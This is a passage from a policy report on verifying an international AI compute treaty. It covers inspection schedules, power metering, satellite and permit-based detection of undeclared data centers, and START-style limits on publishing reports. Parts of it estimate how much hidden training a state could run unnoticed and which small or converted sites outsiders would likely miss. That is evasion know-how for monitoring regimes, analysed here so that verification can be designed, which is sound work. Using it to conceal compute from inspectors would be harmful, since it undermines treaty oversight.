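| 0 | Training stops and crews start to change the network |
| 5 | Last day for the notice of the start |
| 20 | The work ends and the 6,000 chips arrive at the other site |
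| 25 | Last day for the notice of completion, and for the other site to add the chips to its entry |
| 55 | Last day for the first inspection |
| Afterward | Continuous metering, sampled recomputation and short-notice visits |

During the first inspection, the team would trace cables, count the racks and record how power use varies during the declared work. It could also read the serial numbers of 300 chips chosen at random. If 1 percent of the 60,000 listed chips were missing, the team would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one gap. But those 600 missing chips, if running elsewhere, could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days.

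The team could be fairly sure about the building, the network on the day of the visit and most of the chips. It would know less about what the chips did afterward. If the A100 results also held for H100s, a power meter alone could miss hidden work equal to at least 41 percent of the hall's capacity. At 16-bit speeds, that would be enough for 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. With recomputation and the strictest restrictions, the hidden share would fall to 5.9 percent, and the same work would take about 11 months. Inspectors would then have a reasonable chance of noticing a very large training run before it ended, but little chance of noticing a breach of a 10²⁴-operation limit in time, because hidden work could reach that limit in a little over three days.

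The slow links would make hidden training harder than these figures suggest, but no one has measured by how much at a site of this size. If the meter picked up a regular cycle, the owner might say that the hall had been running bulk tests for a customer. Inspectors could ask for the matching records and recompute a sample. The parties would have to agree beforehand how quickly the owner must produce the records, because the owner could return the chips to ordinary serving within hours.

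## Would an unreported site be found, and what would reports give away?

Power meters and chip counts work only at sites inspectors know about. If a state never reports a site, the other side has to find it from outside, and until then the missing notification is not evidence of anything. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they cover controlling known sites more than tracking new chips or finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden sites is the task most likely to become impossible as developers need less computing power to build a dangerous model.

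### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Outsiders can learn a lot about data centers without spies or military satellites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff hear of data centers from company announcements, the press, social media and other databases, then search for them in commercial satellite images. They look for rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. After the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land in images of Madison County and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

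To estimate the power of the computing equipment, they use this formula:

power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units / overhead

Analysts estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. After allowing for heat from other sources, such as lighting, they divide the remaining power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, to get the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit.

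Epoch's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Under a treaty that required notice of every site with at least 15 megawatts of computing equipment, analysts would need an estimate of about 21 megawatts to be roughly 90 percent sure that a site had to be reported, assuming that errors are as often high as low. The owner of a site near the threshold could therefore leave it unreported and plausibly claim that it was too small.

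Misidentified equipment causes larger mistakes. Epoch's staff once estimated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. The number of chips is usually less certain than the power, because Epoch often infers the chip type from the owner's purchases, which an analyst cannot do without knowing the owner.

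The method also works across borders. Epoch AI put Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, although it relied partly on company disclosures.

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. This figure is not a detection rate, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and has concentrated on the United States. The database started with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and had grown to 86 sites by September 2026. This growth suggests that many sites are missing because Epoch has not got to them yet. But most owners of the listed sites had not tried to hide them, so the database is little guide to whether a search would find sites that a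 state was trying to hide.

### Heat, exhaust, power lines and people

Thermal images could help date the start of a site's operation, which an ordinary photograph of a finished building does not show. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, by the satellite company SatVu, claims that the company's 3.5-meter-resolution images often reveal that a site is operating days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu sells these images, so a government would want to test the claim at sites whose opening dates it already knew.

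Sites that generate their own power also produce exhaust. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) uses a NASA satellite instrument to measure pollution from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, about 1.5 kilometers from the data center. The instrument measures hourly over the contiguous United States, so it could not be used to check a Chinese site. Colossus 2 is also one of the largest sites in the world, and a plant one-hundredth the size would be much harder to detect.

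Power lines are easier to see but give less indication of what they supply. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. They suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that none has become a data center. Utility records would show a steady load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines, chemical plants and large hospitals can have one too. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records. A large site doesn't have to get its power from the grid, either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some naval reactors produce enough electricity for a large AI site.

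Permits list equipment and owners that satellites cannot identify. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the documents online. But according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, developers often work through holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. Publication rules also differ between countries, so China would probably learn more from American permits than the United States would from Chinese ones.

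Even if nobody has spotted an unreported building, records of chip sales, customs and production can show that a country has more chips than its declared sites hold, though they do not give the address of the undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips could be traced to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate which countries have the chips.

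People who work at a site or supply it may know its address. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews could contribute to verification within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds suppliers as a source, since data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. It also suggests that odd spending could be a clue, such as an AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations. Small sites have fewer staff and suppliers, so fewer people could report them.

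Most of this evidence would justify a visit but would not prove a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends combining images and open sources with inspections of suspect sites. New START gave no right to visit undeclared sites, so an AI agreement would have to add that right or leave many suspicions unresolved.

### How large could a hidden site be?

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners didn't try to hide them. Below that size, the buildings look increasingly ordinary. The last column gives their figures from a 2023 estimate of how many data centers of all kinds are at least that large.

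| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Data centers this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant beside a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The limit of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which is a small number to base a limit on. A searcher would also need to know how often the software misidentified other buildings as data centers, because even a low error rate would produce many false leads across a whole country.

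Cooling equipment may also fail to give a small site away. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site of 10,000 chips to have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which would look odd beside a building of 2,000 square meters. But Epoch identified the equipment at Abilene, a much larger site, as air-cooled chillers. Abilene is conspicuous because it has so many of them, and a site with a few would look more like a hospital. Epoch says it may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts. Expecting outsiders to find 10-megawatt sites without secret intelligence therefore looks optimistic.

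Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. From the chip records, they derive a rough maximum of about a million chips, which is how many they expect would still have no known owner if further work traced much of the remaining 4.5 million. A million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over a day, so this limit is not reassuring. It also assumes that the hidden site contains no chips with a known owner, but a government could secretly use chips that one of its own companies had bought legally.

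### Conspicuous or dispersed

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that secret construction is unlikely because large data centers need a lot of money and scarce land and chips. Even if a developer spread training over several data centers, each would still be too big to keep secret. The largest sites support this view. Epoch AI measured Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 11 square kilometers and Abilene at 3.5, but Colossus in Memphis, which uses an old factory, at only 0.39.

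Training across many smaller clusters is improving, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that this makes inspections for undeclared sites less effective. If this continues, a state could avoid building anything as visible as Abilene. But dispersal slows training and can also make discovery more likely. Suppose a state replaced one hidden site with ten, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being found in a year. The chance that the other side would find at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If smaller size cut the chance for each site to 5 percent, the total would still be about 40 percent. Dispersal therefore helps a state hide only if each site becomes much harder to find, and finding one might lead investigators to the rest.

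The two sides are also considering different cheaters. *Transformer* discusses a government that watches its own technology companies. That government can follow their chip purchases and ask cloud providers who is renting large amounts of computing. A rival state cannot do either, and the government it suspects may be helping to hide the site, so the claim that large sites are too conspicuous to hide is much stronger for domestic regulation than for a treaty. Between rivals, the claim is convincing for campuses of hundreds of megawatts, which need visible power and cooling, but weak for a converted industrial building of 20 megawatts.

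### What an honest report would give away

If anyone can photograph a campus, a notification mainly reveals its tenant, chips and plans. Epoch says the arrangements between AI developers and the companies that own their data centers are often secret. A competitor who knew the tenant, chip type and opening date could estimate how much computing a developer would have next year. Companies can already buy some of this information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a satellite-based model that SemiAnalysis sells to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. Reporting would give away more about a smaller site that no analyst had noticed.

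Security is a more serious concern because the reports would go to a foreign government. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a state adversary might recruit people throughout an AI project, tamper with its hardware, and analyze its power use and electromagnetic emissions for secrets. A report that named the chip supplier and the operator would help with the recruitment and tampering. The power meters proposed for checking a site's work record some of the signals a spy would want. The owner would therefore want equipment that passes on only a result, such as "no training detected", while the other side would want enough raw data to be sure nobody had altered the result.

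The same report would help an attacker. A register that ranked sites by computing capacity would show which ones to sabotage first, and the diagrams would show where equipment stood inside the boundary. The coordinates would give an attacker little new information about the largest sites, which public databases already locate, but much more about military sites and ordinary-looking buildings.

### Whether exposure steadies deterrence

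Some strategists see this vulnerability as useful. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed the chip records discussed earlier, expect a standoff in which no state rushes for AI dominance because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If restraint depends on the threat of sabotage, hiding data centers would weaken it. More openness could also prevent a mistaken attack on a site that only serves consumers.

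The nuclear comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. New START left mobile missiles free to move because forces that are hard to find were considered stabilizing. A government that fears losing exposed forces in a first strike has a reason to use them early. Data centers are different because a state that lost one could still retaliate with its missiles. This argument would be weaker if armed forces came to depend on AI models running at a few large sites, since an attack on those sites could then look like the start of a wider war.

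Another reply is that a register exposes only the sites that a state reports. A state planning to race for dominance would do the work at unreported sites, so the threat of sabotage would fall mainly on honest owners. Fear of attack could also lead owners to bury their sites or spread them out, which would make outside monitoring harder. The United States might also be more exposed than China. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. If that difference is typical, the United States could lose as much capacity from one successful attack as China would from fourteen.

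The argument for exposure is weaker than the replies to it, at least as a reason to disclose more detail. For deterrence to work, a rival has to know only roughly where the large projects are, which satellites can already show. Diagrams, suppliers' names and the positions of cooling equipment are unnecessary. Exposure can also help prevent a mistaken attack, but only if inspections can show what a site is doing.

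### How the treaties limited exposure

The START negotiators faced the same problem with military secrets. New START's database listed missile factories, but inspectors could not visit them. A submarine in overhaul stayed listed at its home base, so its presence did not open the shipyard to inspection. Test bombers were also exempt.

A party could gain less from two of these exemptions because it had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left its factory and could have at most ten test bombers. Submarines were easier to exempt because they are large, the other side knew how many there were, and one in dry dock could not go on patrol.

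START I also had detailed rules on what the parties could make public, which its commission agreed on 4 May 1994. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* sorts the messages into three groups:

| Rule on publication | Examples |
|---|---|
| Never | Accidental loss of a weapon; serial numbers of mobile missiles; changes to a site boundary; commission business |
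| Three months after the activity ended | New facilities and missile factories; start of work on a silo; closure of a facility; six-monthly data |
| After three months, unless the sender objected | Relocation of a mobile launcher; transfers to another state; requests to clarify a notification |

Even when a party could release the information, it could not publish the other side's original message, any coordinates, or individuals' names and passport numbers. If the first missile had reached a new depot on 1 March 1997 and that counted as the end of the activity, either party could have announced the depot from 1 June, but without its coordinates. Governments could still share the information with officials who needed it for their treaty work. If the commission created a new kind of message, the parties could not use it until they had agreed on rules for publishing it.

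New START had a simpler rule, according to the US commentary from the International Panel on Fissile Materials. A party could publish data about its own weapons and the totals for the three treaty ceilings, but it needed the commission's agreement to publish anything else it had obtained through the treaty. Under both treaties, the other government received the information whether or not it was published.

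### Which limits would suit a private data center

Keeping coordinates confidential would protect small and military sites but would do little for Abilene or Colossus. The right to object to publication is the treaty practice that best suits companies, and it could apply to tenants, chip numbers and links between sites. Under START I, governments held that right, and they were mostly protecting their own information. In an AI agreement, national law would have to require the government to object when a company asked, or the company could lose a trade secret because an official missed a deadline. Publishing only each country's total registered computing capacity, as New START allowed for its ceilings, would give the public useful information without identifying any tenant.

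A three-month delay would suit the report of a finished site if it ran from the day the site opened. It would be too short if it ran from the first report of construction, because the campus may still be more than a year from opening when the delay ends. The owner would need its plans to stay confidential until the site was running or the project was cancelled.

Exempting sites from inspection, as New START did with missile factories, would not work for data centers. A missile factory could not add to the deployed force until missiles left it, and satellites could watch the gate. A data center can produce a forbidden model without anything large leaving the building. The exemption would suit chip factories better, because their manufacturing methods are valuable secrets and inspectors could count finished chips at the exit without entering the production area.

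The submarine rule might help with repairs. If an owner sent 200 accelerators back to the manufacturer, the accelerators could stay listed at their home site, so that the manufacturer's workshop did not become a registered facility. But unlike a submarine in dry dock, an accelerator sent away for repair could be used in another building right away. The rule would therefore need to cap the number of chips away for repair, as New START capped test bombers, and set a time limit for their return.

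The rule limiting inspectors to spaces large enough to hold a listed item would shield little of a data center from inspection, because an accelerator fits in a briefcase. The parties could instead let inspectors open a random sample of racks and let the owner cover equipment unrelated to the count.
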